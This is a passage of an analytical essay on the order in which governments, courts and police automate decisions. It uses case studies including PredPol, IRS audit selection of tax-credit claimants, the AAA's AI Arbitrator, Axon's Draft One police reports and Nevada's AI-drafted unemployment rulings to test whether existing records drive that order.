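The hit rate makes the program look worse than it was. The program issued about 80 predictions a day, and Plainfield, with about 54,000 residents, never had more than 22 reported crimes in one day, so most predictions were bound to fail. A few of the misses may also have been hits, because victims don't report every crime. A fairer test would compare the program's squares with squares that an analyst chose, as the 2015 trials did. But a commander could not have done much with a list of 80 squares a day that produced a hit about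 once every three days. Plainfield paid $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for a second, and then dropped the software. None of the other 37 departments that The Markup asked could name an arrest that had resulted from a prediction.

Kent Police stopped using PredPol in 2018, after five years, because the force could not show that the forecasts had reduced crime. Los Angeles stopped in April 2020, citing cost, a year after its own inspector general could not tell whether the program worked. Santa Cruz, California, one of the first cities to try it, banned predictive policing two months later. In Elgin, Illinois, officers said the predictions resembled what they already knew, and the company warned that the software might not work well where there was little crime. The German state of Baden-Württemberg dropped a burglary program called Precobs in 2019, reportedly because burglaries had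 fallen so far that it had too few records to learn from. Place-based prediction thus needs a steady supply of crime records.

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol product, but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

### What police forces use in 2025 and 2026

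Britain has moved furthest towards mapping crime nationally. At least 33 British police forces have used predictive systems, and 32 of them have used geographic ones, according to Amnesty International UK's *Almost three-quarters of police forces attempt to predict crime by racially profiling*. In August 2025 the government announced an AI crime map for England and Wales, which should be running by 2030, and £4 million for prototypes. The map will use far more data than PredPol's three fields. The UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* says that it will draw on data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records and the behaviour of known offenders.

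The UK government already uses a simpler map. Its knife-crime plan of April 2026 divides England and Wales into 1.46 million hexagons of about 0.1 square kilometres, and all the knife crime that police recorded in the year to March 2025 fell in under 2.5% of them. *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations* reports that the government has shared this map with 27 forces, along with more than £26 million for patrols, knife-detecting arches and facial recognition in the worst areas. The government is therefore spending money where the records are densest. Whether that starts a feedback loop depends on what goes into the map. It shows offences committed with a knife, such as robberies, which victims can report. The plan counts possession of a blade separately, with 28,596 offences in the year to September 2025, and police find many of those by searching people. The government wants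 forces to make stop and search part of their work in hotspots, so if the map included possession offences, searches there would add to the records used to justify further searches.

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists hotspot mapping among current British uses of AI, with a knife-crime model from West Midlands Police as the example. It warns that systems are prone to feedback loops when they take in all recorded crime rather than only the crimes people report.

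American forces buy patrol forecasts as one feature of larger products and have started using AI to write reports from body-camera recordings, as Watford (2026) describes in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*. Some federal agencies search records created by others for suspicious people. According to Techdirt, the news site 404 Media reported in September 2026 that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. The bank records existed long before the patrols did, as the records explanation predicts.

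In 2017 the Netherlands became the first country on the European continent to use place-based prediction nationwide, with a system that scores squares 125 metres wide. Police in Hesse, Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia use software from the American company Palantir to search across databases they already hold. It helps with investigations but does not forecast burglaries. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned using profiling alone to predict that a particular person will commit a crime, but the ban does not cover maps that predict where crime will happen.

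### A map of financial crime

In April 2017 the magazine The New Inquiry published White Collar Crime Risk Zones, a map that applied the methods of predictive policing to financial crime. *Predicting Financial Crime*, by Brian Clifton, Sam Lavigne and Francis Tseng, describes how they built the map. Instead of police reports, they used cases going back to 1964 from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers, and placed each case at the address of the person or firm involved. They added the locations of investment advisers, liquor licences and tax-exempt organizations. They trained a random forest, a method that averages the votes of many decision trees, to estimate the chance of financial crime in each small cell of the map.

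The highest-risk cells were in places such as downtown Manhattan, where the banks are. The paper reports 90.12% accuracy in the confident tone of a sales brochure. That figure means little without the share of cells that had no recorded offence, since a program that always predicted "no crime" would score 90% if nine in ten cells had none. Finally, the three averaged the LinkedIn photos of 7,000 corporate executives to produce the face of a typical suspect.

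Lavigne told BuzzFeed News that the project was partly "a troll, because financial crime is not location-based", and partly sincere, since the police could stop and search men in suits in financial districts just as they stop people elsewhere. The project applies an ordinary crime-prediction method to a regulator's files, so it marks streets full of brokers as risky, just as burglary data would mark streets where people report burglaries. The legal news site Above the Law objected that FINRA covers only some kinds of white-collar crime, which would skew the results. This is true, and it is also a problem with police records of drug crime.

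Missing data can't be why police forces never mapped financial crime, because FINRA's cases were available in digital form and three people with ordinary tools turned them into the map's forecast. Police forces also rarely make forecasts from their own misconduct files. Financial crime went unmapped partly because a patrol car outside an office tower would not stop anyone inside from falsifying a trade. But someone could have used the same forecast to decide which firms to audit.

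## Is it the records, or do volume, law, money and power explain the order?

Good records do not always lead to automation, since police forces could have mapped financial crime from a regulator's files and didn't. The order in which decisions are automated could also depend on the number of cases, the clarity of the rules, the savings managers expect, legal limits, the products on sale, and how easily the people affected can object. Most of these factors favor the same decisions as good records do, so only the cases where they differ help to separate their effects.

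### What each rival predicts

If caseload sets the order, institutions automate their most frequent decisions first. Frequent decisions also leave the most records, so the caseload and records explanations usually predict the same order. Rape sentencing in Sabah and Sarawak is one of the few examples where their predictions probably differ.

Clear rules, one part of what makes a decision suitable for automation, explain well why the Netherlands automated traffic fines early and why Taiwan chose drink-driving cases. They do not explain the early tools at the US Social Security Administration (SSA), where the policies are open to interpretation.

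Expected savings depend on caseload and on who pays for mistakes. The search for savings explains the timing of Australia's Robodebt scheme better than the availability of tax data does.

If vendors set the order, agencies in different places should adopt the same tool soon after a company starts selling it, as many American police departments did with PredPol. This explanation fits the US federal government less well. Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) found in *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government* that agencies' own technologists had built 53% of the AI uses the study profiled.

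The political explanation is that institutions first use software on people who can't easily object, such as benefit claimants and defendants, and leave alone people with unions or lawyers. This fits tools that look for fraud or risk. It is less convincing for Dutch child benefit, or for the US veterans' system that can grant a survivor's claim but not refuse it, because people have little reason to object to being paid sooner.

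Digital records can also come before automation without being the reason for it. An agency that wants to make a decision uniform usually designs a standard form, then stores the answers in a database, and later writes software to use them. Anyone comparing the dates might conclude that the records led to a choice that managers had already made. Something like this happened in the Dutch student grants office and among the SSA's appeals staff.

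Records that someone else created for another purpose are better evidence, because a plan to automate cannot have produced them. Australia's annual income figures qualify, since the tax office collected them to assess tax. So do the electronic files of Brazil's courts, if the 2006 law aimed only to replace paper. But an agency still chooses which outside records to request, so its plans have some influence.

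### Good records and little automation

France has a large archive of court judgments, and a 2016 law required courts to open it to the public. That year the lawyer Michaël Benesty used published rulings to compare how often individual judges rejected migrants' appeals against removal orders, and found large differences. In March 2019 parliament banned anyone from reusing the names of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional conduct, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, accepting that profiles of judges could expose them to pressure and lead litigants to shop for a favourable court.

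A year later the justice ministry authorized DataJust, a program to estimate compensation for bodily injuries from appeal rulings, which it abandoned in 2022. So for a time the state was developing software to analyse injured people's cases while it was a crime to analyse the same kind of rulings judge by judge. This supports the political explanation, because judges were well placed to argue for protection. But comparing judges would have helped litigants or people who oversee courts, without automating any decision, so the ban is better evidence of who can stop an analysis than of which decisions a court automates first.

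Brazil's central repository held more than 386 million lawsuits in August 2025, and its judges had adopted 140 predictive systems, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Brazil* (2025). Yet federal judges told the institute that AI had been deliberately kept out of criminal cases, except for tasks peripheral to the judgment. The National Council of Justice had discouraged predictive models in criminal matters in 2020, with narrow exceptions. The council was influenced by *Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing if they were warned of its limits. No Brazilian court was using predictive AI in criminal matters at the time, so none had a system to defend.

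The National Council of Justice's *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025) went further and barred courts from developing or using tools that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict crimes or reoffending when justifying a judicial decision. Other sensitive uses, such as classifying facts as crimes or applying the law to the facts of a case, count as high-risk. A court that wants a high-risk tool must register it before development begins, assess its impact on rights, and audit it regularly. For a low-risk tool, such as one that transcribes hearings, the court only has to register it before use and review it periodically.

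Rules like these add a fixed amount of work to some projects and not to others, much as missing records do. They should push courts towards sorting and transcribing even where the criminal files are excellent. They can't explain why the Supreme Court started with Victor, which sorts appeals, because Victor dates from 2018, before either set of rules. The rules also bind only the courts. By 2019 at least 30 Brazilian cities had adopted facial recognition, and São Paulo's Detecta platform connects police databases with camera feeds to flag suspicious behaviour.

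Police departments also have usable files on misconduct. They record complaints, uses of force and disciplinary findings against officers whose names and postings they know. In 1994 the Chicago police tried a neural network, trained on the records of about 200 officers who had left the force over misconduct, to find other officers at similar risk. The police union objected, and the department dropped the program within about two years, long before any force used PredPol to choose where to patrol.

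Some police forces did use their files. Walker, Alpert and Kenney (2001), in *Early Warning Systems*, reported that 27% of larger American local forces had a system in 1999 that flagged officers for attention, often by counting complaints or uses of force. A flag usually led to counselling or training. The union's role in Chicago fits the political explanation, though caseload could also explain why forces put more effort into predicting burglary than misconduct. Serious misconduct produces far fewer recorded cases, and 200 examples are few for training a model.

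### Automation without existing records

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, got each week. In 2016 the state replaced the nurses' judgment with a program. An assessor asked the person more than 280 questions, and the program used about 60 of the answers to place them in a category with a fixed number of hours. *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Lecher, 2018) describes how Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. In 2018 a state judge struck the system down because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change.

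Assessors collected the answers the program needed, so it did not depend on old files. Someone already had to visit each person, so a longer questionnaire added little to the cost of a visit. The scoring method did exist beforehand, and came from instruments that researchers had developed for long-term care. This supports the supply of ready-made products as an explanation more than it supports prior records.

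In 2014, Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three groups with a computer-scored interview of 24 questions. The group determined what help a person could get. Poland ended the scheme in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the way the government had introduced it.

Software is poorly suited to judging care needs or job prospects, because both depend on personal circumstances and mistakes are hard to detect. So these cases don't support the view that institutions automate the most suitable decisions first either. They suggest that the records explanation is weaker when an official meets the person anyway and can fill in a form, because missing files then matter much less. Missing files matter more in a check on past years, as in Robodebt, where the agency would have had to ask for old payslips.

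### Whom the US tax agency audits by mail

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) allows a closer comparison, because one agency checks many kinds of income with very different records. Employers report wages to the IRS and withhold tax from them, and taxpayers misreport only 1% of this income, according to the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024). The rate is 6% for income that others report without withholding tax, and 55% for income that hardly anyone else reports, such as a self-employed plumber's takings. The IRS measured these rates for 2014–2016 and assumes in its later projections that they have not changed.

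A computer can compare the wages on a tax return with the employer's figure, and the IRS corrects many returns this way without a formal audit. It has no such figure for a plumber's cash income. *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, from the budget research group CRFB, puts the tax lost on income with little or no outside reporting at $179 billion, or 47% of the tax lost to individual underreporting. Automated checking is therefore strongest on the income that people underreport least. The records themselves cause part of this pattern, because people are less likely to understate a wage that they know their employer has reported, so it is not simply a result of the agency picking easy targets.

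Formal audits give a sharper test. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) tops up the income of low-paid workers, including those who owe no tax. Claimants filed 19% of returns but received just over half of the audits. The IRS conducted 94% of the claimants' audits by mail, and in about two-thirds of them it held back the refund until the audit ended. If a taxpayer does not reply to a mail audit in time, the IRS generally disallows the claim.

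The Dependent Database, a computer program, selected about three-quarters of the audited earned income tax credit (EITC) returns, and no examiner reviewed its choices. It applies rules and risk scores to the return and to other government records, including children's birth records and custody decisions. The law requires that the child be related to the taxpayer and have lived with them for more than half the year. No register records where a child lived, so the program uses birth and custody records as proxies.

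The IRS does not record race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They calculated the audit gap in two ways. One method counts a person with a 70% probability as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one, which mixes the groups and understates the gap. The other measures how steeply audit rates rise with the probability. It overstates the gap, because people with higher probabilities were audited more even within the same race. The researchers checked both errors against voter records from North Carolina, where voters state their race, and concluded that the true gap lay between the two results.

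The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The gap was similar in size among EITC claimants alone, so Black taxpayers' greater use of the credit does not explain it. Examiners' prejudice at the selection stage cannot explain much of it either, because selection was largely automatic and did not use race.

To look for the cause, the researchers used nearly 72,000 returns that the IRS had audited at random. Random audits also catch errors on returns the usual program would never have picked. The researchers trained one model to predict how much credit a claimant had wrongly received, and another to predict all the tax a claimant had failed to report, including tax on hidden business income. Both models used largely the same information the IRS has when it selects returns, and each selected 1.45% of EITC claimants for audit.

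| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The choice of target explains part of the gap. Errors about which children a taxpayer may claim were more common on Black claimants' returns, perhaps partly because an unmarried partner often can't claim a child they help to support. The largest amounts of hidden business income were mostly on other claimants' returns. But even if the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed credits and audited those with the largest overclaims, the audit rates would have been 2.31% for Black claimants and 1.23% for others, a much smaller gap than the actual one. Incomplete records may account for some of the rest, since the birth certificates of children on Black taxpayers'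 returns more often lacked the father's details.

The same records could have been used to target either overclaimed credits or other kinds of underreporting, so they can't be the reason the IRS chose credits. This counts against the strong version of the records claim. The high audit rate for EITC claimants goes back to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration preserved the credit's funding in exchange for stricter enforcement. Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other underreporting.

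Records matter again once the IRS has chosen a return and has to prove the error. Auditing an EITC return cost $369.70 on average if it had substantial business income and $23.09 if it didn't. Someone has to reconstruct a business's takings, whereas the IRS can write to a parent and ask for proof that a child lives with them. Mail audits are cheap partly because the taxpayer has to find the missing record, as people had to find payslips under Robodebt. The IRS then counts a failure to reply against the taxpayer, who may still qualify.

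Switching to total underreporting would raise the share of audits that involve substantial business income from 3% to 93%, and make the average audit about ten times as expensive. With the same number of audits, the switch would still be worth the money, because the returns chosen would contain an average of $10,164 in unreported tax instead of $5,952, for roughly $310 more in staff costs. But for the price of one such audit, an agency short of examiners could do about ten by mail, and ten at $5,952 come to nearly $60,000. That sum overstates what the mail audits would find, since the random audits behind the figures checked almost every line of a return, and the ten extra returns would come from further down the list. Elzayn and colleagues also report that their main pattern largely held when they allowed for the higher cost in choosing returns. Still, a manager with a fixed staff might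 prefer mail audits because the same staff could do many more of them.

Changes in IRS audits after the agency lost staff point the same way. Taxgirl (2026) reports that the additional tax proposed in field audits, which examiners conduct in person, fell from $24.1 billion in 2023 to $19.1 billion in 2025, while the amount proposed in mail audits rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion in 2025. New audits of people with incomes above $400,000 fell by about a quarter in a year, from 58,000 to 43,000, while those of everyone else fell by about a fifth. Overall, audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

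There is still a public reason to check credits. The IRS improperly paid an estimated $28.1 billion in refundable credits in 2025, or 26.5% of the total, according to Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*. But the projected tax loss on poorly recorded income for 2022 was more than six times as large.

In the tax case, politics determined which group was selected, and a shortage of staff favoured the cheap method. Existing records made the automatic selection possible and provided the proxies it used.

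### Counts across governments and firms

Broader counts show that software tends to be used where data are structured. Engstrom and colleagues looked at 142 US federal agencies in 2020 and found that 45% had experimented with AI. The uses they found most often involved structured data, followed by text, images and audio. This fits the records explanation, but there is no count of the decisions agencies could have automated with each type of data. If most of those decisions already had structured records, the same pattern would appear even if agencies chose among them at random. Structured data were also the easiest kind for the software of the time to handle.

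Later lists are longer but no more informative on this point. The IRS alone uses AI in hundreds of ways, as Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*. The 2025 federal inventory, from which Brookings took the 1,600 projects whose origins agencies disclosed, lists only systems that agencies have or are working on, so it can't show what they passed over. *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2025) has the same limitation. It draws on 200 examples from 11 functions of government and names poor data, outdated computer systems and a lack of skills among the obstacles. This evidence supports the weak version of the claim but not the strong one.

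Surveys of private firms have the advantage of including firms that adopted nothing. In *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms*, Zolas, Kroff and colleagues (2020) used a Census Bureau survey that asked about digital records, cloud computing and AI. They found a hierarchy in which most firms that used AI also used the more common technologies, starting with digital information. McElheran, a coauthor of that paper, and other colleagues later reported in *AI Adoption in America* (2024) that fewer than 6% of about 850,000 firms used AI in 2017, though most very large firms used at least some.

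Firms usually digitize before they adopt AI, but the survey can't show that digitization causes adoption. Large firms are more digitized and use more AI, and a firm that intends to use AI may digitize for that purpose. The survey also compares firms with each other, whereas the strong version of the claim is about which of its own decisions an institution automates first. A firm with digital payroll, sales and complaints files could start with decisions in any of those areas.

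In Britain, the suitability of government work for automation can be compared with the actual use of AI. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, Alan Turing Institute, 2024) estimated that central government services handle about 143 million complex but repetitive transactions a year and that 84% of them are highly automatable. Saving one minute on each would free about 1,200 person-years of work annually. The National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes.

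The gap shows that suitability is not enough to get a decision automated. It does not show that records made the difference, because neither study ranked the transactions by the state of their data. Staff may have kept handling some of the 143 million transactions because departments lacked money or feared the consequences of a mistake. The survey was also conducted early in the spread of the language models that might do such work, so a department that had done nothing by then may only have been slow.

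### The main cases side by side

The table lists the cases where an institution, or someone acting for it, gave a reason, or where the reason is fairly clear. The suitability ratings are judgments made with the outcomes already known, so the table can't replace the blind scoring that a proper test would need.

| Case | Digital records beforehand | Main reason given | Suitability | What happened |
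|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch traffic fines | About ten years of case files | New law with fixed fines | High after the law | Fully automated from 1990 |
| SSA appeals tools | Case data, scanned folders | More work without more staff | Low | In use, staff decide |
| Malaysian sentencing (drugs, rape) | Cases from 2014 to 2019 | Consistent sentences | Low | Spread to more courts and offences |
| Taiwan's draft judgments | 25 years of rulings | Simple cases, heavy workload | High for drink-driving | Postponed, then limited to two courts |
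| Brazil's Victor | Electronic files, many as images | Workload | Medium | In use, staff decide |
| US pretrial scores (PSA) | Court and criminal records | No interview needed | Medium | Little effect in a trial in one county |
| Veterans' blood pressure claims | Treatment files with gaps | Objective criteria | High on paper | 16 of 60 sampled decisions inaccurate |
| Robodebt | Annual income only | Budget savings | High with fortnightly income | Unlawful, refunds |
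| British benefit advances | Requests and fraud referrals | Detecting fraud | Medium | Under £5 million saved in three years |
| PredPol | Crime reports | Reducing crime | Medium | Many forces dropped it |
| US tax credit audits | Birth and custody records | Improper payments | Medium | Black taxpayers audited far more often |
| Arkansas care hours | None, new questionnaire | Replacing nurses' discretion | Low | Struck down in court |
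| Chicago police misconduct | Discipline files | Finding officers at risk | Medium | Dropped after union objections |

Unsurprisingly, nearly every system that went ahead had records, which supports the weak version. The strong version has less support. Malaysia, Robodebt and the SSA favour it to different degrees, but traffic fines and Arkansas count against it. So does Taiwan, where the courts could have picked almost any offence from their archive and chose a simple one. In the blood pressure case, the agency gave suitability as its reason but was partly wrong about it.

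A narrower claim fits these cases better. Caseload, budgets, law and politics mostly decide which area an institution tries to automate and whom it leaves alone. Within that area, existing records influence which part of the work software takes over first and which facts it uses. The British benefits department wanted to reduce all kinds of fraud, and the first model it deployed covered advances, where there were requests and referrals to learn from. American courts wanted a quick standard for release before trial, and they adopted a score that used nine items already on file. The IRS had promised to check a credit, and it used birth and custody records to do so. This claim would fail if institutions regularly skipped the well-recorded part of a problem and began with a part that needed new data, as Arkansas did. One case is not enough to reject it, but no one has searched systematically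 for others.

The sample is another reason for caution, because cases like these come to light more often when the decision was a poor one to automate. Robodebt and the Arkansas system became known because people took them to court, and inspectors examined the blood pressure claims. If agencies automated 100 decisions, 90 suitable and 10 unsuitable, and 2% of the suitable ones and half of the unsuitable ones ended in scandal, there would be about two scandals from suitable decisions and five from unsuitable ones. Someone who read only about the scandals would think that agencies usually choose badly, although 90% of the choices in this example were good.

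This selection effect favours the strong version, because a decision with convenient records and little other reason to automate it is the kind that ends in an inquiry. The table has the same bias, since it leaves out uneventful successes such as Dutch child benefit. Elzayn and colleagues avoided a similar problem because the IRS audits some returns at random. The equivalent here would be to sample from an agency's complete list of decisions, including those still on paper, and only then look up which ones had been automated and when.

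## Do AI models that read text and speech remove the need for prior digitization?

Most of the systems compared so far worked from facts stored in fields, such as a birth date, an earlier conviction or a year's income. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language, can also use records that have no fields. Once other software has turned a scanned letter or a recorded hearing into text, the model can summarize it, answer questions about it or draft a decision from it. Older programs did part of this work, such as the one that extracts facts from scanned death certificates for US veterans' survivors, but programmers had to build them for particular documents and facts. With a language model, staff can describe in ordinary sentences what they want from almost any document. Automation therefore no longer requires that information be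 stored in fields, only that someone has recorded it.

In the earlier worked example, an agency chose between automating decision A, which had digital records but was error-prone, and decision B, which had clear rules but only paper files. Suppose a language model cuts the cost of B's data from $6 million to $1 million. If the agency counts errors, B now gains $7.5 million and A still gains $2.0 million, so the choice is no longer close. The model will misread some files, but B would remain the better choice until its error rate rose from 2% to about 9%. An agency that ignores errors would still pick A, though A's apparent lead would shrink from $5.5 million to $0.5 million.

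Models that read text and speech still can't use information that nobody recorded. A transcript usually leaves out a witness's tone, facial expressions and hesitation. A phone call between a caseworker and a landlord leaves no record unless one of them makes a note. Files also lack answers to questions nobody asked, so a Dutch driver's reason for speeding is available to a language model only if an officer asked for it and wrote it down.

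### Construction disputes decided on documents

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a private non-profit that administers arbitrations, in which the two sides let a neutral person settle their dispute instead of a court. In November 2025 it introduced an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes in which both sides agree to a decision based on documents alone. The developers trained it on more than 1,500 past awards (arbitrators' written decisions) and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025).

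In the American Arbitration Association's AI system, as the organization describes it in *AI Arbitrator*, each side uploads a position statement, its evidence and the law it relies on. The software summarizes these, and the parties correct the summaries. It then produces an account of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of issues, which the parties can also comment on. A human arbitrator edits the software's summaries of the key issues and responds to its analysis of them. The software then drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues. The parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so they can catch a misread invoice but not a flaw in the software's reasoning.

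The documents-only rule excludes every case that depends on whether a witness is believable. A perfect transcript would not be enough to decide those cases, because an arbitrator at a hearing also watches the witness and can ask another question. The rule also excludes disputes that are hard in other ways, and the remaining cases tend to involve small sums and fairly standard contracts. An error in one of them is less harmful than a wrongful prison sentence, but it is hard to undo, because US courts can set aside an award only on narrow grounds such as bias or misconduct.

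Good records and suitability therefore favoured the same starting point, as they did with Dutch child benefit. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) said in its launch statement that a narrow use let it test the system properly and that the construction industry wants fast results. But in the AAA's *Faster. Better. Smarter*, its president, Bridget McCormack, said the next use would focus on another "meaty data set", in an area rich in precedent and complexity. Complexity makes a decision less suitable for software, so this is one of the plainest statements by any institution that data guide its order of automation. In Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025), two arbitration lawyers put the training set at about 1,400 cases and call it relatively unique because the cases had no witness testimony. They list finding similar caseloads as one of the obstacles to expansion.

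The AAA has had more trouble finding users. By March 2026 its tool had not produced a first award, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). A party that benefits from delay has little reason to agree. With no awards by then, the advertised savings of 20–25% of the time and at least 35% of the cost must have come from tests. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) gives the AAA's projection that a case taking 60 to 75 days would take 30 to 45, a cut of 40–50%, or about twice the time saved in the tests.

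The AAA nevertheless extended the tool during 2026 to commercial disputes, again limited to documents-only cases between two parties. It also built a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding prediction from that party's own submission and so needs nobody else's consent. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the AAA expects to cover consumer and employment cases eventually. The documents-only rule will be harder to apply to employment cases, since many depend on what a manager said in an unrecorded conversation. In January 2026 the California Senate passed a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI.

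### Police reports from body-camera audio

Axon, the largest supplier of body-worn cameras to American police, sells a program called Draft One that writes the first version of a police report. When an officer stops recording, the audio goes to Axon's servers, where it is transcribed in full. A language model receives the transcript and instructions for writing the report, and writes a first-person narrative as if it were the officer. The American Civil Liberties Union identified the model as OpenAI's GPT-4 (ACLU 2024). The officer edits the draft and submits it. An Axon manager told Police Magazine that the company had turned the model's creativity "down to zero", which presumably means that it chooses the likeliest wording each time. That reduces variation between drafts, but the likeliest wording can still be wrong.

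Draft One ignores the video. Axon's manager told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that audio usually gives a more complete account, because in many minor incidents the crime is over when the officer arrives and the officer spends the visit questioning victims and witnesses. This argument is reasonable for a stolen bicycle but poor for a fight, where the draft will omit who stepped forward first unless somebody says it aloud. Speech can also mislead. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asks how the software would handle a person who says "yeah" throughout a conversation just to show they are listening. In writing, that could look like agreement or even a confession.

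Axon markets Draft One as a way to save officers time. The best test of that claim is *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomized trial by Ian Adams and co-authors in Manchester, New Hampshire. Officers who used the program did not write their reports any faster, possibly because checking and correcting a draft takes about as long as writing a short report. A trial in one department can't settle the question, and the models have improved since, but the result is a reason not to rely on the impressions of officers who like the tool.

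The main dispute has been about the first draft. EFF reported in 2025 that Draft One did not save it, and that an Axon representative had described this as "by design". The officer copied the text into the report, and the original disappeared when the window closed. After that, only the officer could say which sentences came from the software. This matters because a police report is often the only official account of an incident and can influence charges, plea bargains and sentences. If a report says that a man "lunged", a defence lawyer will want to know whether the officer chose that word or kept it from the software's draft.

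Unlike the sentences an officer types and deletes, an AI draft isn't the officer's own words, which weakens the reply Axon could make that unfinished drafts have never been part of the record. Axon also has a use for officers' changes to the drafts. Axon (2025) explains that software summarizes the edits and removes personal details, and that the company keeps the resulting insights indefinitely. The edits can therefore help Axon improve its product, while a defendant can't compare the draft with the report. Members of the public can request finished reports and logs of which officers used the program, according to EFF's guide to such requests, but they can't obtain a draft that no longer exists.

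Two states have passed laws on police reports written with generative AI. Utah's 2025 law requires these reports to carry a notice and officers to certify their accuracy. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, also requires a notice, and makes departments keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report. Those drafts would let researchers measure how much officers change. Some prosecutors have gone further. The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, barred police from using AI to write reports, according to EFF.

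### Unemployment appeals in Nevada

In 2024 Nevada's employment department still had more than 10,000 unresolved unemployment benefit appeals, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. A referee hears each appeal and writes a decision. The department hired Google to automate the writing. The system compares the hearing transcript and case documents with the law, then drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim, which a referee has to sign.

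Unlike the judge in Taiwan's system, who enters the verdict before the program writes anything, the Nevada referee receives a draft that already contains an outcome. The appeal is also poorly suited to software because whether someone left a job for a good reason can depend on whose story the referee believes. The transcript made the decision possible to automate even though the facts had never been entered in structured fields. The AAA would have excluded this kind of case because it has live testimony.

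The backlog made AI drafting attractive. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reports that officials expected the time a referee needs to write a decision to fall from several hours to five minutes in some cases. If the writing takes three hours, 10,000 decisions take 30,000 hours, or almost 18 years of work for one person. But five minutes isn't long enough to check a draft carefully against the hearing. By May 2025 the state and Google were describing the process as four times quicker, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). That gain is much smaller than a cut from three hours to five minutes, and probably more realistic.

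The department tested the tool on old appeals with known outcomes. The tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some documents. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, told The Nevada Independent that staff had fixed both faults, but that teaching the tool to make accurate rulings was taking "a lot longer than we thought". The delay came from problems with accuracy rather than missing records. Officials had approved the contract in August 2024. In March 2026 the department was still rolling the tool out, having spent about $1.1 million of a planned $2.6 million, according to an Associated Press report carried by Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026).

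Some legislators objected that claimants had not consented. The Nevada Independent's opinion piece *Wrong answers, faster* complains that people can't opt out and may not know that software drafted their ruling. Construction companies, by contrast, use the AAA's tool only if they opt in, and by March 2026 they had rarely done so. This contrast somewhat supports the political explanation for the order of automation, since unemployed people have less power to refuse than contractors do.

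### Case notes about families

Child welfare agencies have far more text than numbers. Their caseworkers write notes on visits, phone calls and messages, and many agencies also score each family's risk on standard forms. Critics argued that the scores left out the family's circumstances and that the notes might supply them. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, tested this with an agency in the American Midwest. The agency's team worked with parents trying to get their children back, and the researchers tried to predict whether the child went home.

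Moon and colleagues used two sets of scores. In one, parents rate their own attitudes to raising children, and in the other, caseworkers rate how the family is functioning. The researchers applied topic modelling, a method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to the notes. This turned the text into fields by reducing each family's notes to 19 probabilities, one for each topic. The full set covered 277 families. They trained 14 models on the scores, the notes and combinations of both.

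The best model that used only scores was right 86.4% of the time but identified just 16.7% of the cases in which the child did not go home. The best model that used only notes identified 35.7%. Guessing "not home" for a random fifth of families would identify 20% of these cases on average, and doing so for a random half would identify 50%.

As with the map of financial crime, a program can achieve high accuracy by always predicting the more common outcome. If 38 of 44 children go home and six do not, predicting a return for all 44 is right 86.4% of the time but identifies none of the six. Tossing a coin would identify about half of the six, but would also wrongly flag about 19 of the other children. The notes contained some information that the scores lacked, but Moon and colleagues concluded that neither could predict where children ended up. They recommended using notes to understand how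 cases develop, not to predict them.

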